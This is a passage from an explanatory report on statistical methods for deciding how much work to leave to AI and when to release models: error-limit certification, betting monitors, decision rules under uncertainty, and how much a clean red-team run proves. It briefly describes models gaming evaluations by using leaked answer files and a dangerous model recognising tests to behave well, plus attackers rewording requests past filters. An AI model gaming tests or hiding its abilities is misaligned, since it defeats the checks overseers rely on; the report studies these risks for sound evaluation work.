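Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, ask how much work a firm can leave to AI if at most 5% of the answers it releases may be wrong. One AI model answers questions about financial reports and a second scores each answer. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, up to ten times. If no answer scores high enough, the question goes to a person. The firm must choose the minimum score and how many attempts to allow.

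Fixed-sequence testing is awkward here because the settings have no natural order. Cho and Sun prove that requiring a higher score or allowing fewer attempts does not always lower the error rate among released answers. They use the same kind of p-value as in the insurer's example but start with the settings that have the strongest evidence and require smaller p-values to account for the number of settings. This keeps the chance of approving any setting that breaks the limit to at most 10%.

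The test covered three required scores and ten limits on attempts. With 1,000 graded answers, the method approved nothing in 27 of 30 repetitions, and on average the AI handled 2.5% of new questions. With 5,000 graded answers, it handled 24%, and about 1.2% of its released answers were wrong. A simpler rule, which releases an answer after several high scores in a row, released 77% to 87% of answers when the required score was 0.90 or 0.95, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong.

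The approved setting's error rate was only about a quarter of the permitted rate. The setting required the maximum score of 1.00, and the next option was 0.95. More closely spaced options might have allowed more automation, but they would also have spread the graded answers over more settings and made each harder to approve. The labels were cheaper than a real firm's would be. Cho and Sun graded answers against a public benchmark's answer key, which they corrected with help from an AI tool, so the 5,000 "expert evaluations" did not require 5,000 judgments by experts.

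*READY or Not*, a paper from the data company Scale AI (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), divides the cases into two sets. It uses the first to find the cheapest oversight policy that reaches a reliability target, then freezes that policy and tests it on the second. Because only one policy is tested on the second set, the whole error allowance can go to it instead of being split among many. If that policy fails, the firm needs new cases before it can fairly test another.

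Chatrath and colleagues use a clinical audit as their example. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and the policy determines which answers a clinician checks. They compared 16 agents on 750 cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a joint target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to check 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

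With a 76% target, almost one audit in four can still be wrong, so the study is more useful for showing how to compare agents than as evidence that either is ready for use.

### When the test cases differ from real use

All these guarantees assume that the held-out cases resemble the ones the system will handle later. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases have the same joint probability in any order.

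Kotte calibrated language models on one dataset and used them on another, for tasks such as extracting names from text. The limit failed in 14 of 16 transfers. Kotte also tried a method that adjusts the threshold after every answer, and it failed just as often. That result is doubtful because the published formula lowers the required confidence after an error, which lets the model release more answers instead of fewer.

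Jang and colleagues varied how much conditions in the plant differed from those in calibration. With a 10% mismatch, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and with a 30% mismatch it rose to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the share at 30% mismatch to 9.2%, but an operator can recalibrate only after collecting data under the new conditions.

The mine study shows that ordinary changes can sharply reduce a model's precision. Platte and colleagues compared 112 model designs in three kinds of test. The median precision was 0.99 when the test data came from the same recordings as the training data, 0.80 when they came from a different phone, and 0.53 when a different person carried the phone. Among designs that did well in the first test, those with higher scores tended to do worse in the other two.

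The problem is harder for misuse filters because attackers respond to them. Suppose a developer calibrates a filter on last month's dangerous requests so that it misses at most 5%. Once the filter is in place, people whose requests it blocks will reword them, and the new requests will differ from the old ones in ways the filter is bad at detecting.

An elicitation gap also raises the rate of false releases. If better elicitation would raise success by a quarter, as in the earlier example, a model with a true capability of 30% would score at or below the cut-off of 22 about 37% of the time, more than seven times the intended 5% limit.

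The measured error can also differ from the actual harm. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies sets of filter settings that keep the risk of unsafe text below a limit. But the risk is a score from the same kind of guardrail model that does the filtering. If that model doesn't detect some category of dangerous text, the calibration also counts that text as safe, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

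### When no setting passes

Sometimes no amount of testing can certify a system that does most of the work. Kotte gives a simple formula for the least work that people must keep. Let μ be the error rate if the machine answered everything, α the limit on errors among the answers it gives, and a the share of cases that it passes to a person. In the best case, every case it passes on would have been an error. The errors then add up to no more than α(1 − a) + a, and since this must be at least μ,

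a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

One large model made errors at a rate of 24% when extracting names from news text. To limit errors to 10% of the cases it keeps, it would have to pass at least 15.6% of all cases to people. A small model with an error rate of 42% would have to pass on at least 35.6%. These minimums assume that a model passes on only cases it would get wrong, so real models have to pass on more. A firm can calculate the minimum before it builds anything else. If that would leave people with too much of the work, changing the threshold won't help and the firm needs a better model.

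Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, with limits of up to 20%. The best of three statistical methods, a betting method of the kind described below, certified 80 of them, about one in nine. The simplest method, which ignores how much the errors vary, certified 51.

A good setting can also go unapproved for lack of evidence. Cho and Sun repeated their study on 1,676 difficult questions. One setting had an error rate of 1.5%, but with a 5% limit the method never approved it, even with 800 graded answers. Under their rules, the setting needed at least 88 error-free answers of its own. It released answers to fewer than a fifth of the questions, so most of the 800 graded answers belonged to looser settings. With a 10% limit, the setting needed at least 43 error-free answers, and the method approved it in 22 of 30 repetitions.

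If no setting passes and the developer raises the limit until one does, the 5% guarantee no longer holds, because the developer is choosing the limit to fit the data, just as it might have chosen the best-looking setting. A developer that may need a looser limit should decide in advance what it will try and in what order. If it hasn't, it should collect new cases or leave the work to people.

### Limits that hold over many decisions

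A 5% limit on each decision allows errors to accumulate. If a developer tests twenty models that are all exactly at the threshold, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false release is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The figure is lower if most of the models are harmless, falling to 19% if four of the twenty are dangerous. The test errors may also not be independent. If the same weak elicitation affects all twenty tests, false releases are likely to occur together.

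The developer can apply the 5% limit to the whole series of releases. Splitting it equally among twenty releases allows 0.25% for each. In the running example, the cut-off then falls from 22 tasks to 17, so the developer would have to hold the model that solved 20. It would also hold 73% of harmless models with a true rate of 20%, up from 26%. If the number of releases is unknown, the developer can make each share smaller than the last so that the total never exceeds 5%. For example, it can allot 3% to the first release, 0.76% to the second and 0.34% to the third, but if the shares keep shrinking in this pattern, the twentieth release gets less than 0.01%.

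The same problem arises when a firm keeps checking one system. Suppose it tests a new batch of an agent's work every week and loosens the setting as soon as a batch passes at the 5% level. An agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 93% chance of passing at least once within a year.

Bounds that are valid at every moment solve this. They rest on Ville's inequality, a result about gambling. If a gambler can't go into debt and the odds are never in their favour, the chance that they ever multiply their money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long they play. A firm can turn this into a test by starting with one imaginary unit of money and betting, case by case, that the agent's answer is correct. Kotte multiplies the money after each case by

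1 + κ(α − r),

where α is the limit, r is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and κ is the size of the bet, chosen before the answer is known. If α is 5% and κ is 0.5, a correct answer multiplies the money by 1.025 and an error by 0.525. For an agent with an error rate of exactly 5%, this is a fair bet, and for a worse agent it is a losing one. Money that grows to 20 units is therefore good evidence that the agent is within the limit, and the firm can check the total as often as it likes.

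At this stake, the money reaches 20 units after 122 correct answers in a row, and each error cancels about 26 correct ones. A test with a fixed number of cases needs only 59 correct answers with no errors. The betting test needs more because it lets the firm check the results at any time and continue after an inconclusive result without starting again.

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) build a controller on this principle. In their example, a hospital's question-answering model is updated weekly, and the hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and citations. The controller keeps a separate betting account for each of 15 confidence thresholds and uses the loosest threshold whose account has grown large enough. The thresholds share one error budget, and when conditions may have changed, the controller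 can open new accounts with a smaller share of that budget.

Khosravi and Huo ran 480 simulated streams of answers on eight sets of medical, legal, financial and other questions, and none broke its limit. In the main comparison, the controller released 53% of answers on average, while five rival online methods broke the limit in every stream. The limits ranged from 5% to 25%. For each set of questions, Khosravi and Huo used the lowest limit at which at least one older method released any answers.

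They also arranged questions in 16 deliberately unfavourable orders. Again no stream broke the limit, but in nine of them the controller released no answers at all. Khosravi and Huo nevertheless say in their abstract that it keeps releasing answers in every case. Kotte similarly found that a betting monitor certified none of the 16 transfers between datasets, although it released 65% to 97% of answers where the limit was achievable. Withholding answers may well be the right response to such a shift, but a firm that buys one of these systems should expect it to stop releasing answers when conditions change.

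Both methods require prompt feedback on whether each answer was correct. An insurer can get it by auditing claims, and a hospital by running its automatic checks. A developer that releases a model with a hazardous skill seldom learns who used the model or for what, so it has no stream of results to bet on. It has to set its limit before release and divide its error budget across the models it expects to test.

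## What if no probability can be trusted?

The expected-cost rule requires a probability that the model is dangerous. In the running example, estimates of that probability ranged from 0.6% to 28%, depending on what the testers assumed about their test. A developer with no good grounds for choosing one estimate can't apply the rule directly. Setting a limit on the error rate doesn't solve this problem, because the limit fails when testers have missed part of what the model can do. The developer can still compare how badly each option could turn out, and decision theorists have proposed several ways to do this.

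### When more data would not help

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and credible assumptions can only narrow it to a range. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) contrasts this with sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Take the variant of the running example in which the model solved 20 tasks properly, failed 68, and found the answers to another 12 in a file the testers had left behind. Nobody knows how many of those 12 it would have solved honestly. If q is that share, the model's success rate is

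0.88 × (20/88) + 0.12 × q = 0.20 + 0.12q.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the rate lies between 20% and 32%, ignoring sampling error in the choice of tasks. The range is 12 percentage points wide because 12% of the tasks have no usable result. Testing 1,000 tasks would not change the range if the same fault affected 12% of them, and the 30% threshold would still fall inside it.

The usual approach is to assume that the missing results resemble the others, which gives 22.7% here. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object that this assumption is rarely credible outside well-run randomised experiments. For instance, a model might look for leaked answers mainly on the tasks it can't solve. They also object to putting a prior on the possible assumptions, because there is often little credible basis for choosing one. Manski calls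 exact conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude".

Dominitz and Manski prefer to start with no assumptions and then add weak ones. In the example, the rate exceeds 30% only if the model would have solved more than ten of the 12 tasks. Testers who can't say what q is may still be confident that it is below 60%, because the model solved only 23% of the other tasks. The upper limit on the rate is then 27.2%, below the threshold.

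An elicitation gap is a harder case of the same problem. If we assume nothing about what better prompting would achieve, the model might have passed all 80 tasks it failed in the original example, so its success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Assuming that better prompting would raise the measured rate by at most a quarter lowers the upper limit to 25%, but few testers could defend that assumption. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

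Separate studies can narrow a range if they measure the same thing. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records put a survival rate at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all their patients, it must be between 50% and 60%. Those limits come from the second and third ranges, so the first has no effect on the result even though it is the narrowest.

Manski argues that if the final range still includes values on both sides of the threshold, the decision-maker can consider every credible value, without settling on one, and look for an action that does tolerably well under all of them. Nobody can prove such a choice optimal, so he claims only that it is reasonable.

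### Three rules on one table

Suppose a developer can release a model to everyone, offer it only to vetted customers, or hold it. The losses below are invented and are all on the same scale.

| | Loss if the model is safe | Loss if it is dangerous | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Limited release | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Hold | 10 | 0 | **10** |

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It maximises the minimum gain or, when outcomes are measured as losses, minimises the maximum loss. Here the developer would hold the model.

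Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and in 1951 suggested minimax regret. The regret of an option is its loss minus the smallest loss available in the same state of the world, which is also how the expected-cost rule measures the cost of an error. The decision-maker finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option with the smallest one. In this table the best option in each state has a loss of zero, so regrets equal losses and the developer would again hold the model.

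Neither rule uses any probability. But people who distrust a single figure may still agree on a range, such as a 2% to 15% chance of danger. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for such cases. The simplest is Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), which means calculating each option's expected loss at the probability in the range that is worst for that option, then choosing the option with the smallest of these losses.

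| | Expected loss at 2% | Expected loss at 15% | Worst in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Limited release | 4.3 | 6.4 | **6.4** |
| Hold | 9.8 | 8.5 | 9.8 |

Limited release is now the best option. The worst case for holding back the model is a low chance of danger, because the restriction is then probably unnecessary.

The ends of the range can be rough estimates. With the lower end at 2%, any upper end from 4.8% to 36% leads to the same choice. But if the range runs from 0% to 100%, the rule becomes ordinary maximin, as Troffaes points out, and the developer again holds the model.

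Some of the other rules produce a shortlist instead of a single choice. One removes any option that another option beats at every probability in the range. Limited release beats a hold at all probabilities up to 23%, so this rule removes the hold and keeps the other two options. Troffaes notes that such shortlists can only shrink as the range narrows, whereas Γ-maximin usually selects a single option even when people know nothing about the probability.

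If the range is widened to 2–40%, Γ-maximin tells the developer to hold the model, because the worst expected loss is then 10.4 for limited release and still 9.8 for a hold. This comparison is odd because it evaluates limited release at a 40% chance of danger and a hold at 2%, and both can't be true. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) uses a measure that compares options at the same probability. For each option, it is the most that switching to another could reduce expected loss at any one probability in the range. That is 4.4 for limited release and 7.8 for a hold, so limited release remains the choice.

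### When most of the harm would happen anyway

The next table describes a model whose abilities are already available elsewhere, perhaps because another developer has published a similar one. Holding back this model would prevent little of the harm.

| | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| Limited release | 4 | 95 | 95 | **4** |
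| Hold | 10 | 92 | **92** | 10 |

Maximin still leads to a hold, because a hold has the smallest worst-case loss, 92. Minimax regret leads to limited release. If the model is dangerous, a loss of 92 is unavoidable, so the regrets in that column are only 8, 3 and 0. Moving from limited release to a hold would reduce the loss by 3 if the model is dangerous and increase it by 6 if it is safe.

The two rules give different results because maximin counts the unavoidable loss of 92, while minimax regret subtracts it. If the developer entered only the harm its decision could affect, the second column would read 8, 3 and 0, and maximin would also lead to limited release. Anyone using maximin therefore has to decide first whether to count harm that no option prevents, a choice that doesn't affect the result under minimax regret.

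*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same problem in energy planning. If Britain switches its home heating to hydrogen, the new pipes and plants will be very expensive however many power stations it builds. A planner who chooses how many power stations to build by minimising the largest possible cost could end up planning only for the hydrogen future, because total costs are highest there.

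They also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.329. Minimising expected cost, which requires knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, would give 0.325. In problems this simple, minimising the largest regret does almost as well without using the probabilities. The gap would probably be larger if one scenario were much more likely than the other.

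### What maximin guarantees, and what it ignores

Maximin limits the worst possible loss. In the first table, a developer that holds the model can't lose more than 10, whatever the model turns out to be like. That matters most when a loss would be impossible to recover from. The rule also suits decisions against an opponent because an attacker, unlike the weather, looks for the weakest safeguard. A developer who plans for the average attack may be planning for one that nobody will make. Officials have another reason to like rules without probabilities. Anderson and Zachary note that a clear-cut procedure protects public bodies from suspicions of favouritism when their decisions determine whether individual firms succeed or fail.

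The main objection to maximin is that it ignores how unlikely the worst case is. If the chance of danger in the first table were one in a million, the expected loss would be 0.0001 from release and almost 10 from a hold, yet maximin would still require a hold. Anderson and Zachary show that maximin is the limit of expected utility as risk aversion grows without bound, so that any scenario with a positive probability can determine the choice.

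A defender of maximin can fairly reply that a developer who knows the chance is one in a million has a probability it trusts and shouldn't be using maximin. But most developers could at least rule out some probabilities, and Γ-maximin lets them use that knowledge while keeping a guarantee about the worst expected loss.

The choice also depends on which scenarios someone thought to list, which is a harder problem. Suppose the first table also included a scenario in which criminals attack hospitals with other tools and the new model would have helped defenders stop them, with losses of 0 for release, 5 for limited release and 30 for a hold. The hold's worst loss would rise from 10 to 30, and the maximin choice would change from a hold to limited release.

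Minimax regret is just as exposed, and in this case it makes the same switch. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use it to avoid arbitrary probabilities may only be replacing them with an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They find that when a decision sets n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. For a single quantity, such as how many hours an agent may work unattended, that means at most two scenarios, however many the planners wrote down.

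### Regret and the option nobody wants

Under minimax regret, a needless restriction causes regret just as a false release does. Manski explains that when a decision rests on a test, the regret in a given true state is the probability of making the wrong decision multiplied by the resulting loss.

In the running example, minimizing the largest regret gives a cut-off without any prior odds. Suppose losses grow with the distance from the 30% threshold, and each point of distance is 20 times as bad when a dangerous model is released as when a harmless one is held. If the standard error is 4 points, the cut-off that minimizes the largest regret is 25.6%, about 1.1 standard errors below the threshold. The earlier cut-off for a cost ratio of 20 was 23.3%, but it was based on equal harm from a model just over the threshold and one far above it. With losses that grow with distance, the expected-cost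 rule with a flat prior would give a cut-off of 25.4%, which is nearly the same as the 25.6% found without a prior.

That calculation accounts only for random variation in which tasks were chosen. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reviews minimax-regret rules by Jörg Stoye and others for cases in which the data are noisy and even unlimited data would only narrow the answer to a range.

Another attraction is that the rule can favour a mixture. Suppose a hospital group's present checks catch between 70% and 80% of dangerous drug combinations, and a new AI tool catches between 60% and 95%. Under maximin, the group keeps its present checks everywhere, because 70% is better than 60%. If it has to use one method everywhere, minimax regret leads to the tool, which could be at most 20 points worse than the present checks, while they could be up to 25 points worse than the tool. If the group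 can divide its wards, Manski's formula assigns the tool to

25/(25 + 20) = 56%

of them, and the largest regret falls from 20 points to 11.

Dividing the wards works here because the harm is proportional to the number that get the worse method. Dividing users would not work for a model that helps people make pathogens. Giving such a model to 56% of users might be almost as dangerous as giving it to all of them, since one user can be enough to cause the harm.

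Being able to mix options also protects against slanted evidence. *Identification Design* (2025) considers people who design treatment studies to influence whoever acts on the results. It proves that a designer can lead a regret-minimiser to any treatment, whatever the truth, if the regret-minimiser must choose only one. The designer can't do this if the regret-minimiser can mix treatments. This is a reason for caution when a regulator must say yes or no based on tests the developer designed.

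The best-known weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options it selects. In the second table, the rule led to limited release. We could add a crash programme of holding the model and paying for emergency defences, with a loss of 40 if the model is safe and 82 if it is dangerous.

| | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
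|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Limited release | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Hold | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Crash programme | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The crash programme has by far the largest regret, so the developer rejects it. But including it raises every other option's regret in the dangerous state by 10, which changes the choice from limited release to a hold. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit this. Similarly, a group that wanted a model held could propose an expensive programme just to change the result.

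Comparing options two at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the preferences can form a cycle. Suppose that across three scenarios option A has losses of 0, 1 and 2, option B has losses of 1, 2 and 0, and option C has losses of 2, 0 and 1. Minimax regret favours B over A, C over B, and A over C.

One reply is that the crash programme was relevant to the decision, because it showed that 10 points of harm that had looked unavoidable could be avoided, and a decision-maker might reasonably care about that. Under one of the eight axioms from which Stoye derives minimax regret, adding an option that isn't chosen can't change the decision if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good. That axiom doesn't cover the crash programme, because the programme is the best option if the model is dangerous.

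A second reply questions the importance of consistency. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, want decision theory to improve the results of actual decisions and do not treat consistency across hypothetical choices as valuable in itself. On this view, a developer facing three options need not worry about what it would have chosen from four.

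This doesn't help with gaming, which changes the real list of options. A regulator could close the list before anyone calculates regrets and admit only options that somebody is prepared to carry out. It could also measure regret against the median option instead of the best one, a variant that Anderson and Zachary define. In the example, limited release then ranks first with or without the crash programme. But the median still depends on the list, so enough extra proposals could move it.

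### Is a rough probability better than none?

A Bayesian objects to both rules because people who refuse to state a probability act on one anyway. In the first table, holding the model has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of danger is above 23%. A developer that holds the model because of maximin is acting as if it believed the chance were that high. If its staff are all sure the chance is lower, they know enough to reject the hold.

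Maximin and minimax regret do worse on the second table. There, release has the lowest expected loss if the chance of danger is below 44%, limited release if it is between 44% and 67%, and a hold if it is higher. Release is therefore the best choice for a developer confident that the chance is no more than 15%, but neither rule selects it, because neither takes that 15% limit into account.

Savage supplied the theory behind this objection in 1954, three years after proposing minimax regret. He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. Any rule that implies no probabilities must therefore break at least one of the axioms. Anderson and Zachary accept the general point but add that some of the conditions behind such theorems fit real planning poorly. Savage's theorem requires an infinite set of scenarios,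 and many later ones require people to have preferences between lotteries over actions.

The opposite worry is that a rough probability will be treated as a good one. Troffaes illustrates this with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet is best below 40%, another between 40% and 67%, and a third above that. If someone picks a figure from the range only because the formula requires one, that arbitrary figure determines which bet they choose. Γ-maximin leads to a fourth bet, which is safe because it pays the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, but it isn't the best bet at any probability in the range.

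When there are only two options, minimising the largest regret leads to the same choice a Bayesian would make using the midpoint of the probability range. Dominitz and Manski consider a doctor who must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively, and who knows only a range for the chance of illness. To minimise the largest regret, the doctor should treat aggressively if the midpoint of the range is above the usual break-even probability. In the running example, the range from 0.6% to 28% has a midpoint of 14.3%. This is above the break-even probability of 4.8% for a cost ratio of 20, so the developer should hold the model.

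The midpoint depends mostly on the upper end of the range. If experts can agree only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.01% and 10%, the midpoint is about 5%, and it would hardly change if the lower end were a hundred times smaller. People who want a restriction then have a reason to argue for a higher upper end, and the midpoint rule doesn't help decide which experts to believe.

Climate economists have faced these questions for longer. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reports that their most common response, when they can't assign probabilities, is to change the assumptions and see whether the conclusion still holds. Some have used minimax regret instead. Manski and two colleagues applied it to six prominent climate models, treating each as possibly correct instead of averaging their forecasts. Dominitz and Manski now think this approach was too rigid,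 because all six models might be wrong and some should be taken more seriously than others.

Their remedy is to give each scenario a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply the regrets in that scenario by it. The weights need not add up to 1, so people can add a scenario without lowering the other weights. In the first table, suppose the safe state has a weight of 1 and the dangerous state a weight of 0.2. The largest weighted regrets are then 20 for release, 4 for limited release and 10 for a hold, so the developer chooses limited release. It would make the same choice with any weight for the dangerous state between 0.04 and 0.5. Weighting fails with maximin, because giving a scenario more weight can move the choice away from the option that is best in that scenario.

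Dominitz and Manski also let decision-makers assign a weight to surprises that nobody has listed, provided they can set a limit on how much better or worse one option might do than another if a surprise occurred. When the surprises would mostly count against release, a large enough weight on them reproduces the precautionary principle. Dominitz and Manski admit that this weight may be hard to choose. A sceptic will ask why someone who can't defend a 20% probability should find it easier to defend a weight of 0.2. They plan to ask real decision-makers for such weights but have not yet done those studies.

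## When is it better to test more before deciding?

The rules so far use only the evidence already available, but a developer can often gather more. Testing takes money and time, so another test is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision and that change would be worth more than the money and time spent.

### What another test is worth

The value of information is the amount by which a test lowers the expected loss. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it on the assumption that the decision-maker makes the best use of the result. If a developer would release its model whatever the result, the test has no value for that decision.

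In the running example with clustered tasks, the chance of danger is 7.5%. With L = 20, and counting a needless restriction as 1, releasing the model has an expected loss of 1.49 and holding it 0.93, so the developer should hold it. A perfect test would prevent both errors and reduce the expected loss from 0.93 to zero, so no test is worth more than 0.93. If holding a harmless model loses $10 million in sales, that limit is $9.3 million.

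Real tests are worth less. Suppose the developer writes 100 new tasks in 20 new families and pools the results with the old ones, which lowers the standard error from 6.9 points to 4.9. The developer should then release the model if it solves 23 or fewer of the new tasks, which has about a 65% chance of happening. The expected cost falls from 0.93 to 0.44, so the new tasks are worth 0.49, or $4.9 million. A hundred more variants of the old tasks would be worth only 0.09, because they barely lower the standard error. The benefit of adding new families also shrinks quickly. Forty would be worth 0.61, so the second twenty add only 0.12.

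The value of a perfect test depends heavily on the first score. For simplicity, the table keeps the standard error at 6.9 points throughout.

| First score | Chance the true rate exceeds 30% | Best choice without more testing | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Release | 0.04 |
| 15% | 1.5% | Release | 0.30 |
| 20% | 7.5% | Hold | 0.93 |
| 25% | 24% | Hold | 0.76 |
| 30% | 50% | Hold | 0.50 |
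| 40% | 93% | Hold | 0.07 |

More testing is most valuable near the cut-off of 18.4%, where releasing a model and holding it back have the same expected cost. A developer with several models to check should spend its testing budget on the ones that scored close to the cut-off, not on the ones that look most dangerous.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies the legal idea of necessity to the same problem. An evaluation is necessary only if no less burdensome one would be as effective, and the burden can include disrupting a model's deployment or building a new dataset. The article warns that no single measure captures everything an evaluation reveals. The value of information is one such measure, but it applies only to one decision whose costs people have already agreed on.

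### What a clean result proves

Developers often report that testers sent a model hundreds of harmful requests and got no harmful output. In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur, from the research group at the security company APIsec, worked out how much such a result should change anyone's mind.

The calculation compares a model that produces harmful output at some worrying rate p with an acceptable one that does so half as often. A model with rate p gets through n independent prompts without harmful output with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run therefore multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by the likelihood ratio

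[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run on all 520 multiplies the odds of danger by 0.77, which lowers a 50% chance only to 44%.

Under the expected-cost rule, the odds after the test must be no higher than 1/L. The likelihood ratio must therefore be no higher than an evidence threshold,

τ = 1/(L × prior odds),

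and solving for the number of prompts gives

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)], or roughly 2 × ln(1/τ)/p.

With L = 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01, which gives the figures of 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. Prior evidence of safety shortens the test. If the prior odds of danger were one to nine, τ would be 0.09 and 478 prompts would be enough for a harm rate of 1 in 100.

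A test run with no harmful outputs also gives an upper bound on the harm rate without requiring prior odds. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, the upper 95% bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. (Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer.) That may be far above a tolerable rate. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance.

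For very rare harms, no affordable set of prompts is large enough. If the rate of harm that would make a model dangerous is below about 1 in 70,000, seeing no harm in 100,000 prompts reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by less than half. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks for such harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

In the preprint, Kaur also defends benchmarks against people who think them worthless. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean run on 520 prompts cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nearly 14. Kaur says this outweighs a single observed failure, which is true but easy to misread, because a single failure in 520 prompts is also evidence of safety and cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nearly seven. At that rate, a dangerous model would produce about five harmful outputs and an acceptable one between two and three.

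A single harmful output is much stronger evidence when the question is whether a model can do something at all, because one that testers can reproduce shows that it can.

### Better tests and longer tests

Harm rates depend partly on the testers, so Kaur also describes a test by its success rates against dangerous models and against acceptable ones. The gap between these two rates is what matters.

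In one of the preprint's invented examples, a team of experts attacks a model in a campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds of danger fall by a factor of

(1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

A benchmark aimed at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts for the same result. Another team also succeeds against 90% of dangerous models, but it succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones too, so five failed campaigns by this team cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If a developer reports only the 90% success rate, readers can't tell the two teams apart.

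The difference in value is even larger than these factors imply, because they apply only if the attack fails. All five of the second team's campaigns would fail against an acceptable model less than once in 10,000 times. In the running example, with a 7.5% chance of danger and L = 20, one campaign by the first team is worth 0.68, while five by the second are worth about 0.03, even if the developer makes the best use of mixed results.

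Testers can estimate the success rate against dangerous models by attacking a model they know has the capability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate, since testers would need models they already know are acceptable.

A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt builds on the answers to the one before. Counting a hundred prompts from one campaign as a hundred independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

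### How far to trust the sample sizes

The test needs 915 clean prompts if we assume that an acceptable model has a halved harm rate, but 459 would provide the same evidence if we assumed that it never produced harmful output. If acceptable models do have a harm rate of 1 in 200, almost none will pass, because each has only about a 1% chance of getting through 915 prompts without a harmful output.

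A developer with an acceptable but imperfect model therefore needs a test that tolerates some failures, which requires more prompts. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a harm rate of 0.5% and one of 1%. Eight public test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting that difference.

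The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, but test writers often make many versions of one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 within each template, the design effect is 3.4, so the number of prompts needed rises from 915 to roughly 3,100. Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal for four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were judged harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is more relevant to users.

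Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem, because adding prompts doesn't help. If a dangerous model has a 2% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout, even a million clean prompts can't cut the odds of danger by more than a factor of 50. At L = 100 and even prior odds, the developer needs to cut them by a factor of 100.

A clean run is also not evidence about real use unless the test prompts resemble what users will send. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. But most of those people were not trying to cause harm, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

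### Deciding the clear cases and measuring the rest

When there are many cases to decide, evaluators can focus further testing on those that the existing evidence doesn't settle. Mansouri and Arai (2026) tried this in *Deployment-complete benchmarking* on two public scientific datasets, neither of which concerns dangerous AI.

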